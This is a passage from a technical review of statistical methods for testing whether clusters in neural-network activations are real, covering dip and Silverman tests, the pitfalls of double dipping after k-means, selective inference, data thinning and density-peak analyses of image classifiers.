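Here Wⱼ is the sum of squared distances from the nⱼ points of group j to their own centroid, Tⱼ is the sum of their squared distances to the overall mean, and g sets the strength of the weighting. With g = 0, the formula gives the ordinary cluster index. With g = 0.5, the correct partition of the 990 and 10 points scores 0.15, and the cut through the large cluster scores 0.54. A matched Gaussian's best score is still about 0.36, so the correct partition now scores well below it.

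The weighted test strongly supported both partitions of the kidney tumours. Keefe and Marron suggest trying g = 0, 0.25 and 0.5 and using the value with the strongest z-score. This again favours the real data unless the same selection is applied to each artificial dataset. They advise against g = 1 because it tends to split off one or two outliers whatever the structure. In a language model, even a moderate g might mainly separate the few tokens with massive activations from the rest.

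### Significance and size

A very small p-value does not mean that the clusters are pronounced. In *Temporal sequences of brain activity at rest are constrained by white matter*, Cornblath, Ashourvan and colleagues (2018) used k-means to sort moments of brain activity into five states. The data came from scans of 879 young people, with one number for each of 462 brain regions at each moment. To check that the states were real, they compared silhouette scores for 40 participants with scores from artificial recordings. Scores from the real recordings were higher by 0.047 on average (t = 115, p < 10⁻¹⁵).

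The silhouette runs from −1 to 1, so a gain of 0.047 is small. The t-value is so large partly because the test treated 27,600 real and artificial moments as separate observations. With a hundredth as many observations, the same difference would have given t = 11.5. Successive scans were three seconds apart and resembled one another, so they provided less evidence than the same number of independent observations would have. Comparing a single average score for the real data with the averages of many artificial datasets would have avoided this problem.

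The null model is a more serious problem. Cornblath and colleagues preserved how each region's activity changed over time but removed the correlations between regions, which made the artificial cloud much rounder than the real one. In the earlier calculation, a single Gaussian in many dimensions scored about 0.11 when its first component held 20% of the variance, and a round one scored almost zero. Those figures are for two groups and ordinary distances, while the brain study used five groups and correlation distances. Still, they show that covariance alone can produce a difference larger than 0.047.

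The distinction matters even more for activations, because researchers can collect millions of them. Suppose a layer has a cluster index of 0.870 and its matched Gaussian has one of 0.873. The difference is 0.4 standard deviations with 400 activations, 3 with 25,000 and 19 with a million. In every case, the cut removes only 0.3 percentage points more of the variance from the real data than from the Gaussian.

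A small difference in the index can also hide well-separated clusters, since noise in thousands of directions dilutes it. Dividing the variance removed from the real data by the variance removed from the matched Gaussian cancels much of this dilution:

| Data (large sample) | Removed from the data | Removed from the matched Gaussian | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Gaussian on a line | 63.7% | 63.7% | 1.00 |
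| Two Gaussians on a line, means 3 standard deviations apart | 74.7% | 63.7% | 1.17 |
| Uniform on a line | 75.0% | 63.7% | 1.18 |
| Two Gaussians in 2,880 dimensions, means 5.4 standard deviations apart | 0.25% | 0.18% | 1.38 |
| Nine in ten points near 0, the rest spread evenly up to 1 | 88% | 63.7% | 1.38 |

The ratio makes the two clusters in 2,880 dimensions easy to see, although the index differs from the matched Gaussian's by only 0.0007. But the skewed data in the last row have the same ratio even though they have a single peak. A researcher has to check whether the density drops between the groups to tell these two cases apart.

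## Tests for more than one density peak

Two standard tests check directly for a drop in density between groups. Both require one-dimensional data, so a researcher must first reduce each activation, or each pair of activations, to one number. This reduction can create or hide a gap, and the choice of reduction often affects the result more than the choice of test.

### Hartigan's dip test

The cumulative distribution F(x) is the share of points at or below x, and its slope is the density. F curves upward where the density rises and downward where it falls. Becquart, Archimbaud and colleagues (2026), in *A Note on the Folding Test of Unimodality*, define a distribution as having a single peak if F curves upward before the peak and downward after it. If there are two peaks, F curves upward again as the density rises toward the second.

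Hartigan and Hartigan (1985), in *The Dip Test of Unimodality*, measure how far a sample departs from this shape:

D = min_G max_x |Fₙ(x) − G(x)|.

Here Fₙ is the cumulative distribution of the n data points, and G ranges over all unimodal cumulative distributions. The dip D is the largest vertical distance between Fₙ and the closest G. For a large sample from two equal Gaussians three standard deviations apart, D is about 0.016.

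The test computes its p-value by comparing D with the dips of uniform samples of the same size. The cumulative distribution of a uniform variable is a straight line, on the border between curving upward and curving downward, so any random wiggle breaks the unimodal shape. A Gaussian's cumulative distribution is already curved, so a unimodal G can follow most small wiggles in it. Hartigan and Hartigan call the uniform the least favourable unimodal distribution for large samples. A test calibrated on uniform samples gives false positives about 5% of the time for uniform data and much less often for Gaussian data.

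This caution reduces the test's power. To be significant at the 5% level, D must exceed roughly 0.047 with 100 points and 0.015 with 1,000. Detecting the two Gaussians above would therefore take about 1,000 points, and Maechler, in *Hartigan's Dip Test Statistic for Unimodality*, notes that the result is usually not significant with 50 points from each. Small clusters are much harder to detect. In the earlier example with 99% of the points around 0 and 1% around 8, the dip is only 0.002, which would take more than 50,000 points to detect.

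The null hypothesis in R Documentation's *Hartigans' Dip Test for Unimodality* also includes the assumption that draws are independent, so the earlier warning about sentences from the same run through a maze applies too.

### Silverman's critical bandwidth

Silverman's test starts from a smoothed histogram, called a kernel density estimate. It places a Gaussian bump of width h on every data point and averages the bumps:

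f̂(x) = (1/nh) Σᵢ φ((x − xᵢ)/h),

where φ is the standard normal density. A small h gives many peaks, and they merge as h grows. The critical bandwidth h_crit is the smallest h that leaves a single peak.

For equal Gaussians at −a and +a with standard deviation 1, smoothing raises each variance to 1 + h². By the two-standard-deviation rule, h_crit in a large sample is √(a² − 1), which is 1.12 for a = 1.5. For a = 0.8, the density already has a single peak, so h_crit is 0.

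To get a p-value, one draws many artificial samples from the density estimate at h_crit, rescales them to the variance of the data, and finds the fraction that still have more than one peak at that bandwidth. In *On a Test for Multimodality Based on Kernel Density Estimates*, Silverman (1981) proves that, under some conditions, h_crit shrinks to zero as the sample grows if the underlying density has one peak, but stays above some positive value if it has more. He adds that the resampling may make the test conservative. The software that Adolfsson and colleagues used applies a later correction for this.

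The critical bandwidth, h_crit, depends much more on how far apart the peaks are than on how many points they contain. For the clusters of 99% and 1%, h_crit is about 1.7. This is higher than for the two equal Gaussians, although the dip is only an eighth as large. *Measuring and Decomposing Mode Separation via the Canonical Diffusion* (2026) reports a similar disagreement on real data. Along one direction with an asymmetric distribution, the dip test gave p = 0.234 and Silverman's test gave p < 0.002.

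In *Clusterability-Based Assessment of Potentially Noisy Views for Multi-View Clustering*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use h_crit divided by the standard deviation as a graded score instead of a p-value. This avoids a yes-or-no verdict that depends on sample size, but a single distant point can raise the score.

### Reducing activations to one number

One option is to examine the distribution of distances between all pairs of activations. Two tight, well-separated clusters produce short distances within clusters and long ones between them, so the distribution has two peaks. Three clusters can also produce one peak at short distances and one at long distances, so the number of peaks does not give the number of clusters. A set of 25,000 activations has 312 million pairs, so a researcher would test a sample of them.

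Another option is to test whether the activations' positions along the first principal component have more than one peak. Wang and Ye (2024), in *Deep Clustering Evaluation*, include such a dip test in a procedure for comparing clusterings of network embeddings. They discard embeddings that show no sign of several peaks, but skip the test if it would discard all of them. This may be reasonable for ranking partitions, but the procedure therefore cannot conclude that there are no clusters.

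A researcher can also choose a direction for a reason, such as the line from the average activation for prose to the average for computer code. The direction must not come from the activations being tested. The line between two k-means centroids fails this condition, because k-means has already separated the groups along it.

### Results on simulated data

Ackerman, Adolfsson and Brownstein (2016), in *An Effective and Efficient Approach for Clusterability Evaluation*, applied both tests to pairwise distances in 17 types of simulated data, with 1,000 datasets of each type. For single Gaussians in 2, 3 and 10 dimensions, the dip test never reported clusters and Silverman's test did so in about 4% of datasets. For data with several clusters, both tests found them in at least 97.9% of datasets.

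Adolfsson and colleagues extended the comparison to 31 types of data and to other ways of reducing the data. The table gives the percentage of datasets in which each method indicated more than one peak at the 5% significance level.

| Data | Dip, distances | Silverman, distances | Dip, first component | Silverman, first component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Gaussian, 50 dimensions | 0.0 | 3.3 | 0.2 | 6.4 |
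| One Gaussian and one outlier | 0.0 | 98.7 | 0.5 | 99.8 |
| One heavy-tailed cluster | 0.7 | 57.3 | 0.0 | 46.3 |
| Three close clusters, 2 dimensions | 99.6 | 100 | 80.1 | 97.4 |
| Two "partially overlapping" clusters, 50 dimensions | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| One circle | 1.0 | 30.9 | 90.9 | 98.8 |
| Two parallel lines | 100 | 88.9 | 0.0 | 5.5 |

High power on the close clusters is easier to achieve because they are still well separated. The three close clusters have centres at least five standard deviations apart. The two clusters in 50 dimensions overlap in any single coordinate, where their means differ by 1.5 standard deviations, but their means are 10.6 standard deviations apart over all 50 coordinates. These simulations therefore provide little evidence about power to detect weaker clusters in a layer with thousands of units.

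The tests differ most on outliers. Adding one outlier changes the cumulative distribution by at most 1/n, so it barely affects the dip. But the outlier gets its own bump in Silverman's density estimate, and that bump disappears only at a large h. Adolfsson and colleagues let the user decide whether to count outliers as small clusters. That is reasonable for a distant point, but the heavy-tailed cluster comes from a distribution with a single peak, so Silverman's 57.3% is a high rate of false positives.

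In a language model, tokens with massive activations have the same effect. If one token in 1,000 lies far from the rest, Silverman's test will probably detect those tokens, however the others are arranged. The dip they cause is at most 0.0005, which is too small for the dip test to detect without hundreds of thousands of activations.

### Two peaks without a gap

The circle has no gap, yet both tests nearly always report several peaks along its first principal component. Flattening a circle onto a line piles up points at the two ends, where the circle runs almost at right angles to the line. The dip of the flattened circle is 0.061, almost four times that of the two Gaussians. A half circle flattened onto its first component has the same distribution. So if a layer represents sentiment along a half circle, the dip test on the first component will report two peaks, even though the reviews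 range continuously from angry to delighted.

A histogram of pairwise distances can also have several peaks when the density has only one. Suppose half of a layer's activations come from a round Gaussian with standard deviation 1 in each of 2,880 dimensions, and the other half from one with the same centre and standard deviation 1.5. The density falls steadily from the shared centre, so it has one peak. But two points from the narrow Gaussian are about 76 apart, two from the wide one about 114, and one from each about 97. These distances have standard deviations of only 1 to 1.5, so the histogram has three sharp peaks. The data do have two mixture components, but no region of low density separates them.

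Boutin and Bradford (2019), in *A highly likely clusterable data model with no clusters*, construct data that appear to split in two when projected onto many different lines. Each point is a randomly chosen corner of a box in many dimensions. The box's first two sides are equal, and each later side's squared length is r times that of the side before it. They count a division as a clustering only if the variance between the groups exceeds the variance within them. When r is at most 2, no division along a side of the box meets this condition. But when r = 1.2, one of these divisions does meet it after projection onto about 10% of random directions. The means of the projected groups are then more than two within-group standard deviations apart, which would give two peaks if the groups were equal Gaussians.

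Whether this is a false alarm depends on the definition of a cluster. If a cluster is a density peak, the box has one at every corner, so a test that detects several peaks is correct. The variance condition is a poor definition by itself, since cutting a one-dimensional Gaussian in half satisfies it. The activations of a layer that encodes many independent yes-or-no features with different strengths would resemble the box, with a gap along each feature but no single partition that stands out.

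### Gaps that disappear in one dimension

In many dimensions, distances can hide clear clusters. Distances between points of a round Gaussian, about √(2d) when each of the d dimensions has variance 1, have a standard deviation of about 1 whatever d is. If the points come from two such Gaussians with centres a distance Δ apart, the average rises by only about

Δ²/(2√(2d)).

In the earlier example of two kinds of input 5.4 standard deviations apart in 2,880 dimensions, the rise is 0.19. The distances within and between clusters form two nearly identical bell curves, which merge into one peak. The centres would have to be about 17 standard deviations apart for the histogram to show two peaks. The first principal component works much better here because it keeps the full separation of 5.4, while a random direction would typically keep about 0.1.

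The reverse happens with the parallel lines in the table. A test on the distances detects the gap, but a test on the first component misses it, as it does for the two long parallel clusters discussed earlier. Testing the second component as well would help in both cases, if the researcher corrects for the number of tests.

In *Melodic contour does not cluster*, Cornelissen, Zuidema and colleagues (2026) tested whether the melodies of song phrases fall into types such as "arch" and "descending". They represented each phrase by 50 pitches and first checked their method on artificial melodies. The dip test on ordinary distances failed to detect five separate clusters built into these melodies (p ≈ 1). They then used UMAP, which maps data nonlinearly into fewer dimensions, and measured distances in a ten-dimensional map. With these distances, the test detected the artificial clusters and correctly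 found none in artificial melodies without them. It also found no evidence of clusters in the real phrases.

UMAP can create clusters that the data do not contain, so a positive result would have been hard to interpret. Cornelissen and colleagues argue that this strengthens their negative result. Their control is equally important, because without it the p-value of 1 on ordinary distances would have looked like evidence for a continuum. But the control shows only that the method can detect five well-separated clusters, and the method could still miss weaker ones.

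### Tests that use several dimensions

In *A Multivariate Unimodality Test Harnessing the Dip Statistic of Mahalanobis Distances*, Kolyvakis and Likas (2023) try to give the distance test a firmer basis. They project the data onto a few random dimensions, pick a data point, and measure its distances to the others, adjusted for the covariance. They raise these distances to a chosen power to account for the greater volume of space farther from the point, then apply the dip test. They repeat the procedure with other projections and points.

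Their proof that unimodal data pass the test assumes that the choice of point does not matter, but it can matter even in one dimension. For example, a mixture of a narrow and a wide Gaussian with the same centre has a single peak. Measured from a point partway down the wide Gaussian, however, the density of distances falls at first and then rises to a second peak at the distance to the centre. Random projection also reduces the separation between real clusters. In the 2,880-dimensional example, projecting onto 100 random dimensions reduces it from 5.4 standard deviations to about 1.

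Lin and Fukuyama (2025), in *DRtool*, test for a gap between two chosen groups without projecting the points onto a line. They join all the points into a minimum spanning tree, the network of links with the smallest total length, and count the paths that cross between the groups. Few crossings suggest a gap. Their null model is a unimodal distribution with as little density as possible near the boundary, so that an ordinary thinning of the points does not count as a gap. Finding this distribution exactly is intractable, so they assume that the number of crossings is proportional to the density near the boundary. It is uncertain how well this assumption holds in a layer with thousands of units.

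The folding test, which also has a multivariate version, folds the data around a point and measures how much the variance falls. For symmetric data on a line folded at the centre, the remaining variance equals the within-group variance after splitting the data there into two groups. Much like the gap statistic, the test compares this with the result for uniform data, where 25% of the variance remains, so it also misses two equal Gaussians three standard deviations apart. Becquart and colleagues show that it also misses three equal, narrow, evenly spaced clumps, and they correct this by folding the data a second time.

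### Disagreements with a Gaussian null

These tests check for clusters in the density sense, and the one-dimensional versions check only along the line or list of distances tested. SigClust instead tests whether k-means reduces the variance more than it would for a single Gaussian. The two approaches can therefore give different results for the same layer and both be correct. The table shows the results to expect from large samples.

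| Data | SigClust | Test for several peaks |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform on a line | Rejects one Gaussian | Finds one peak |
| Two equal Gaussians on a line, 1.6 standard deviations apart | Rejects one Gaussian | Finds one peak |
| 99% of points around 0, 1% around 8 | Does not reject | Finds two peaks |
| Two long parallel clusters | Does not reject | Finds two peaks on the second component, one on the first |
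| Thin ring | Rejects one Gaussian | Finds two peaks on the first component |

In the second row, the best cut removes 66.0% of the variance, compared with 63.7% for a Gaussian. SigClust will detect this difference given enough points, but more data will not make a peak test find two peaks, because the density has only one. The ring is more troublesome because both tests reject their null hypotheses even though the data have no gap. A plot of the first two components would reveal a simple ring, but a continuum that curves through many dimensions may not be visible in any plot of two components.

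## Comparing groups that k-means itself created

SigClust and the dip test test for clusters in the activations as a whole. Many analyses instead test whether the groups that k-means returned differ from one another. They nearly always do, because k-means divides the data to make them different. Statisticians call this circular testing, or double dipping, because the same data are used to create the groups and to test them.

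Take 100 draws from a single Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and cut them at the mean, as k-means would. The averages of the two halves lie 2√(2/π), or about 1.60, apart. The cut also reduces the spread, so the standard deviation within each half is only √(1 − 2/π), or about 0.60. The halves therefore differ by 2.65 pooled standard deviations. A t-test multiplies this number by √(n₁n₂/n), which is 5 for two groups of 50:

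t = 2.65 × 5 ≈ 13.

A t above 2 would be significant at the 5% level. Here t is 13, which gives a p-value of about 10⁻²³ even though there is only one population. With 25,000 draws, t would be about 209. K-means violates the t-test's assumption that the groups were fixed before the data were seen, because it uses the data to choose them.

Real data give equally extreme results. *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering* (Gao, Bien and Witten, 2020) used Ward's method to divide 600 immune cells of a single type into three groups, based on the activity of 500 genes in each cell. A standard test for equal means gave p < 10⁻³⁰⁷ for all three pairs of groups. In simulations from *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance* (Chen and Gao, 2026), such a test rejected true null hypotheses 85% to 100% of the time.

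### Units, probes and the line between centroids

Researchers who cluster activations often look for the units that differ most between the groups. Suppose the layer is a single Gaussian, its first principal component holds 20% of the variance, and k-means splits the activations into two groups along that component. A unit whose correlation with the component is ρ then has group means that differ by 1.60ρ standard deviations. With 25,000 activations, any unit with a correlation above about 0.034 is significant at the 5% level, even after correcting for tests on 2,880 units. A unit with a correlation of 0.45, which is typical if all units have equal variance, has a t-statistic of about 60. The top units show where k-means split the activations, but their p-values add no information. Clustering on half the units and testing the other half doesn't help, because the units are correlated.

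Researchers also often train a linear probe, a classifier that adds up the units' values with learned weights, to predict the group label. Because the boundaries between k-means groups are flat, a probe that used the centroids as its weights, with a suitable constant for each group, would predict every label correctly, even on new activations. An accuracy of 99% is therefore expected whether or not the activations contain clusters. A lower accuracy mostly means that the probe had too little training data or too many constraints on its weights.

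Some researchers project the activations onto the line between two centroids and run a dip test. When there are many more activations than dimensions, this is less misleading than the t-test, because a single Gaussian projected onto any fixed line has one peak. With few activations, the line fits the noise. Two random halves of n points from a round Gaussian in d dimensions lie about 2√(d/n) standard deviations apart along the line between their centroids. For 400 points in 4,096 dimensions that is 6.4, so the projection has two clear peaks even before k-means improves the partition. A gap also appears if k-means cuts a continuum into three slices and the researcher tests only the outer two.

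### Held-out activations

Clustering one half of the data and running the t-test on the other half doesn't fix the problem, because the held-out points still need group labels, and they are usually assigned to the nearest centroid. Suppose we draw 200 points from one Gaussian and cluster the first 100. The boundary between the clusters falls near the mean, so it splits the other 100 points into a low half and a high half, and their t-statistic is again about 13. Gao and colleagues instead labelled each held-out point by its nearest neighbours in the training half, and the test still rejected the null hypothesis far too often. Chen and Witten (2022) found the same for k-means in *Selective inference for k-means clustering*.

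For any cut through any data, the points above the cut have a higher average than the points below it. The difference that the t-test detects on held-out data is therefore real, but it is not evidence of clusters.

Holding out data does help with the dip test. A researcher can run k-means on half of the activations, draw a line through two of the centroids, and project the other half onto it. The dip test doesn't use the held-out points' labels, so the noise that shaped the line can't create a second peak in their projections.

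### Selective inference

Selective inference keeps the comparison of means but changes the reference distribution. It calculates how often the groups would lie this far apart among only those datasets in which the clustering would have produced the same groups. Gao and colleagues developed such a test for hierarchical clustering, and Chen and Witten extended it to k-means. Both treat each point as an unknown true value μᵢ plus Gaussian noise. The noise is independent between points and has a known variance σ² in every dimension. The null hypothesis is that the average of the μᵢ is the same in both groups. The k-means version has four steps:

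1. Run k-means and measure the distance D between the centroids of the two groups.
2. Consider sliding the two groups together or apart along the line between their centroids, without changing their shapes or moving any other point. Call the new distance φ.
3. Find every φ at which k-means would still return the same groups. Chen and Witten require the same assignments at every iteration of Lloyd's algorithm, which turns this step into a list of quadratic inequalities.
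4. For groups fixed in advance, φ would be σ√(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) times the length of a list of d independent standard normal numbers. Restrict this distribution to the values from step 3. The p-value is the share of it at or above D.

In the example with 100 draws, D is 1.60, and the point nearest the cut is typically about 0.0125 away from it. The halves can therefore move only 0.025 closer together before that point changes sides. K-means would have returned these groups only if D were at least about 1.57. Under that condition, the probability that D is 1.60 or more, which is the selective p-value, is 0.37. Without the restriction in step 3, the probability would be about 10⁻¹⁵. If there were an empty strip of 0.1 on each side of the cut, the selective p-value would be 0.0005.

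For the 600 immune cells, the selective p-values were 0.20, 0.27 and 0.70. For a mixture of three cell types, all three p-values were below 10⁻²⁷. The test can also miss obvious differences when the observed distance between two groups is close to the smallest distance that would still produce the same groups. For example, when Gao and colleagues divided 107 penguins into five groups by bill and flipper length, three pairs of groups from different species looked far apart on the plot but had p-values between 0.07 and 0.71.

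Several extensions cover other comparisons. *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (2023) tests one feature at a time, which is a valid alternative to searching for units that differ between clusters. *Selective inference for multiple pairs of clusters after K-means clustering* (2024) tests several groups together, and *Hierarchical Clustering With Confidence* (2025) adds randomness to hierarchical clustering to get a valid p-value at every merge.

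### Equal means and the absence of clusters

Even a valid test of equal means does not test for clusters. Suppose the same 100 numbers are sentiment scores, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the rest of the spread comes from true values that vary smoothly between reviews. The selective p-value then falls from 0.37 to 0.02, and across many such samples it would be below 0.05 nearly half the time. These rejections are correct because reviews in the upper half really are more positive on average, but the reviews still form a single continuous population.

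Something similar may have happened when Chen and Witten divided 1,500 images of handwritten zeros into six groups. Most selective p-values were not small, but some were, mainly for pairs of groups whose average images looked different. Handwritten zeros can vary smoothly in slant and width, so groups of them can have different means without any gap between the groups.

Clusters can also share a mean, as the earlier ring and its central cluster do, and a test of equal means then gives no basis for separating them.

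### What counts as noise in a layer

The sentiment example shows how much depends on σ, and a network layer has no obvious σ. A network normally computes the same activation whenever it processes the same input, so there is no measurement error to estimate. The researcher has to use variation between inputs instead, and decide how much of that variation to treat as noise. Gao and colleagues estimated the covariance from 9,303 other cells of the same type. Someone testing a layer usually has no such reference sample, because nobody knows which activations come from a single population.

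Estimating the covariance from the clustered data causes other problems. Chen and Gao tried two estimates with the k-means test. The covariance within the k-means groups is too small in the direction of the cut, and using it led to false positives in 16.1% of cases at the 5% level. The covariance of the whole sample is too large when real clusters exist. In one simulation, using it reduced the share of real differences detected from 78% to 18%.

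Their own test avoids the estimate. It randomly rearranges the points in the two groups, drawing from all arrangements with the same combined mean and covariance, and keeps only those for which the clustering returns the same two groups. The p-value is the share of the kept arrangements in which the groups are at least as far apart as in the original data, measured by Hotelling's T², the many-dimensional version of the squared t-statistic. The test rejected 5.7% of 900 true null hypotheses and detected 99% of the real differences in the simulation above.

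This test uses a stricter null hypothesis, that all points in the two groups have the same true value. It also assumes Gaussian noise, so under the null all the points come from one Gaussian, much as in SigClust. This null suits activations better because an elongated cloud no longer counts as a difference in means. But a curved or skewed continuum could still cause a rejection. The two groups must also contain at least two more points than dimensions, or 2,882 points for a layer with 2,880 units.

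All these tests assume that rows are independent. The maze study's sentences probably violate this assumption, because each run contributes many of them. The test in *Post-clustering Inference under Dependence* (González-Delgado, Deronzier and colleagues, 2023) allows rows to depend on one another, but a researcher would have to know or estimate how strongly sentences from the same run are related.

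*Selective Inference for Deep Clustering in Latent Spaces* (Mizui, Shiraishi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing groups found in a network layer. The method runs k-means on the output of a fixed network with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. Such a network is piecewise linear as the input data move along a line, so the range of permitted distances can still be computed one piece at a time. In simulations without clusters, the test kept false positives below 5%, while the ordinary test exceeded that in every setting. However, it compares the groups on the network's inputs, not on its activations. It also assumes Gaussian inputs with known covariance and a network trained on other data. Gene measurements can roughly meet these assumptions after a transformation, but the tokens of a text cannot.

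### Data thinning

Splitting the rows fails because a held-out point can't be labeled without using its position. *Data thinning for convolution-closed distributions* (2023) describes how to split every observation into independent parts instead. Each row then appears in both parts, so its label from one part can be used in the other. According to *Generalized Data Thinning Using Sufficient Statistics* (2023), splitting a sample by rows and thinning each observation are special cases of the same principle.

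Hivert, Agniel and colleagues (2024), in *Practical limitations for real-life application of data fission and data thinning*, give the recipe for a Gaussian observation X with covariance Σ:

1. Draw artificial noise W from a Gaussian with mean zero and the same covariance Σ.
2. Form X⁽¹⁾ = X + τW and X⁽²⁾ = X − W/τ, where τ controls how much information each part keeps.
3. Run k-means on the X⁽¹⁾ of all rows.
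4. Give each row's label to its X⁽²⁾, and run the t-test on those.

The covariance between the two parts is Σ minus the covariance of W, so it is zero only if W has covariance Σ. In the example with 100 draws and τ = 1, t is usually between −2 and 2 when the thinning is correct. If the researcher assumes a variance of 0.5 when the true variance is 1, the two parts have a correlation of 1/3, and t averages about 2.8.

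Thinning therefore needs the same information as selective inference. Hivert and colleagues show that real clusters make this worse. The covariance of the whole dataset is larger than the covariance within each cluster, so thinning with it leaves the two parts of a point correlated within its cluster. If k-means then splits a real cluster in two, the t-test gives false positives. It also loses power to detect real differences, because the cluster structure remains in only one of the two parts. Thinning should use the covariance within each cluster, but estimating that requires knowing the clusters.

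### The two-cluster test

*Two-cluster test* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the comparison of means with a check on how the groups mix at their border. The test first finds boundary points, which are pairs of points, one from each group, that are each other's nearest neighbour in the other group. For each boundary point, it counts how many of the seven nearest neighbours belong to the point's own group. If the border runs through a single cluster, each neighbour should be equally likely to be on either side, so the count should follow a binomial distribution with seven trials and probability 0.5. The probability that all seven neighbours belong to the point's own group is then 1/128, or 0.0078. Fisher's method combines the p-values of all boundary points into one.

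They tried the test on 11 synthetic and 12 real datasets with known clusters. When they cut each true cluster in half at the median of its first feature, the test correctly found no significant difference for 89.9% of these pairs of halves on average. Three standard two-sample tests did so for only about 10%. For pairs of different clusters in the real datasets, the new test detected the difference 78.9% of the time, while the standard tests nearly always did.

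The test thus gave false positives about 10% of the time at a nominal level of 5%, and missed about a fifth of the real differences. The false positives are likely due in part to Fisher's method, which assumes independent p-values, whereas nearby boundary points share many neighbours. Liu and colleagues call the performance far from satisfactory and note that the p-values tend to be larger in high dimensions. None of their datasets had more than 60 dimensions, so the error rates are weak evidence of how the test would perform on a layer with thousands of units. However, the test doesn't require the noise covariance or any assumption about the clustering method. Its null hypothesis is that both groups belong to the same cluster, which is closer to the question of whether the layer has clusters than a null hypothesis of equal means.

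## What clustering studies of network layers have shown

The best evidence for clusters comes from the last layers of image classifiers, where training pulls the classes apart. A classifier outputs one number per class, and training adjusts the network to give the correct class a high number and the others low ones. Doimo (2025), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, describes this as a pressure that moves the images of each class towards one corner of a simplex, a shape whose corners are all equally far apart.

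### Neural collapse

If training continues after the network classifies every training image correctly, the activations of each class in the last hidden layer can shrink almost to a single point, with the points for different classes equally far from one another. Vardan Papyan, X. Y. Han and David Donoho named this neural collapse in 2020. Fully collapsed classes are clusters in all three senses: mixture components, density peaks, and compact, separated groups.

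Even here, k-means finds the clusters only if the user asks for the right number. Dividing C equally large collapsed classes into k groups of whole classes leaves

W/T = (C − k)/(C − 1)

of the variance, whichever classes share a group. With 300 classes, each extra group removes another 0.33% of the variance until W reaches zero at k = 300. A researcher who tried k = 2 to 12 would see a straight line without an elbow, and W would give no reason to group huskies with wolves rather than with teapots. The silhouette score would be 1 for 300 groups, but only about 0.007 for two groups of 150 classes each.

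### Density peaks in ResNet152

Neural collapse concerns the end of the network. Doimo looked for clusters at many depths of ResNet152, an image classifier with 152 layers. He used 90,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with 300 images from each of 300 classes. His method needs neither class labels nor a value of k:

1. Estimate the intrinsic dimension d, the number of directions in which the activations extend locally.
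2. Estimate the density at each point as ρ = 30/(Nω_d r^d), where N is the number of points, r is the distance to the 30th nearest neighbour and ω_d is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions.
3. Treat a point as a peak if it is denser than its 30 nearest neighbours and is not among the 30 nearest neighbours of any denser point. Put every other point in the same group as its nearest neighbour of higher density.
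4. Find the densest point on the border between two groups, called the saddle. Merge the groups unless the peak is denser than the saddle by more than sampling error would explain.

With his settings, a peak must be about 5.4 times as dense as the saddle to survive the last step. Two equal Gaussians on a line, three standard deviations apart, would merge, because their peaks are only about 1.6 times as dense as the midpoint. The requirement is easier to meet in many dimensions, because density depends on the d-th power of distance. In 20 dimensions, points near a saddle need to be only about 9% farther from their neighbours than points near a peak. The groups are therefore clusters in the density sense, but may not be compact or far apart.

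The peaks changed a great deal with depth:

| Layer | Density peaks |
|---|---|
| Input | Two large ones, roughly for light and dark images |
| 34 | One |
| 97 to 142 | Two large ones, mostly animals and mostly objects |
| 148 | Many smaller ones, some for single classes and some for groups such as birds or ships |
| Output | 229, most of them dominated by one class |

Doimo compared the peaks with the classes using the adjusted Rand index, which is about 0 for a random grouping and 1 for a perfect match. For the 300 classes, the index stayed at zero until layer 142 and then rose to 0.55 at the output. From layer 142 to layer 151, the share of a point's 30 nearest neighbours in its own class rose from 10% to 72%.

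Doimo also trained linear probes on five sixths of the images and tested them on the rest. The probes' accuracy rose almost steadily from layer to layer, including layers where no density peak corresponded to a class. Their accuracy at telling animals from objects levelled off around layer 124, where nearly all images still lay in two large peaks. A successful probe is therefore not evidence of clusters. As Doimo explains, a probe learns from labels and can divide the data even where the density is uniform, whereas his method finds groups only where the density drops between them.

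The peaks at the output are hard to explain as slices of a single continuum, because the method required density to drop between peaks and did not use the labels. The classes had not fully collapsed, because fully collapsed classes would all be equally far apart, and the saddles between similar dog breeds were denser than those between unrelated animals. The images also came from the network's training set, and new images might form less distinct peaks.

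The single peak at layer 34 is weaker evidence. The intrinsic dimension is highest there, and Doimo notes that differences between peaks and saddles are more often significant when the dimension is low. The number of peaks also depends on the density estimation method. When he let the number of neighbours vary from point to point, he found 354 peaks at the output instead of 229, and 49 in the input images instead of four.

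### Networks trained without labels, and untrained networks

Doimo repeated the analysis on other image networks, including iGPT, which was trained without class labels to generate images. The table gives results for the output layer of each network except iGPT, for which it uses layer 20, where neighbours were most alike.

| Network | Trained on class labels | Neighbours of the same class | Match between peaks and classes |
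|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Yes | 37% | 0.05 |
| VGG19 | Yes | 80% | 0.33 |
| ResNet152 | Yes | 83% | 0.55 |
| Vision Transformer | Yes | 75% | 0.55 |
| iGPT, layer 20 | No | 35% | About 0 |

In iGPT, more than a third of an image's neighbours shared its class, even though there were 300 classes, but the density peaks did not correspond to the classes in any layer. A network can place similar inputs near one another without leaving gaps between classes. Even in classifiers, the share of same-class neighbours can be a poor indicator of clusters. VGG19 had nearly as many same-class neighbours as ResNet152, but most of VGG19's images lay in large density peaks that mixed several classes.

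Another control is an untrained network, whose weights are random. It has the same architecture and receives the same images, so any clusters in its activations cannot come from learning. Doimo found between about 50 and 100 peaks in every layer he examined of an untrained ResNet152. Someone who counted peaks only in the trained network might have attributed all of them to training.

He then trained the network and followed its output layer. The number of peaks rose from 57 before training to 137 after two passes through the data and 394 after ninety. Before training, 67% of the images lay in peaks of more than 10,000 images each, and by the thirteenth pass no peaks of that size remained. The match with the 300 classes grew steadily to 0.45. Training did create the class clusters, but because there were already peaks before training, the evidence for this is the change in their size and content.

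The activations of an untrained network can contain clusters, so the network cannot serve as a cluster-free null model. Random weights can pass on groups that already exist in the input, such as light and dark images, and can also change the covariance of the activations. Comparing trained and untrained networks shows what training added, but each network still needs its own test for clusters.

### Clusters of mathematical solutions

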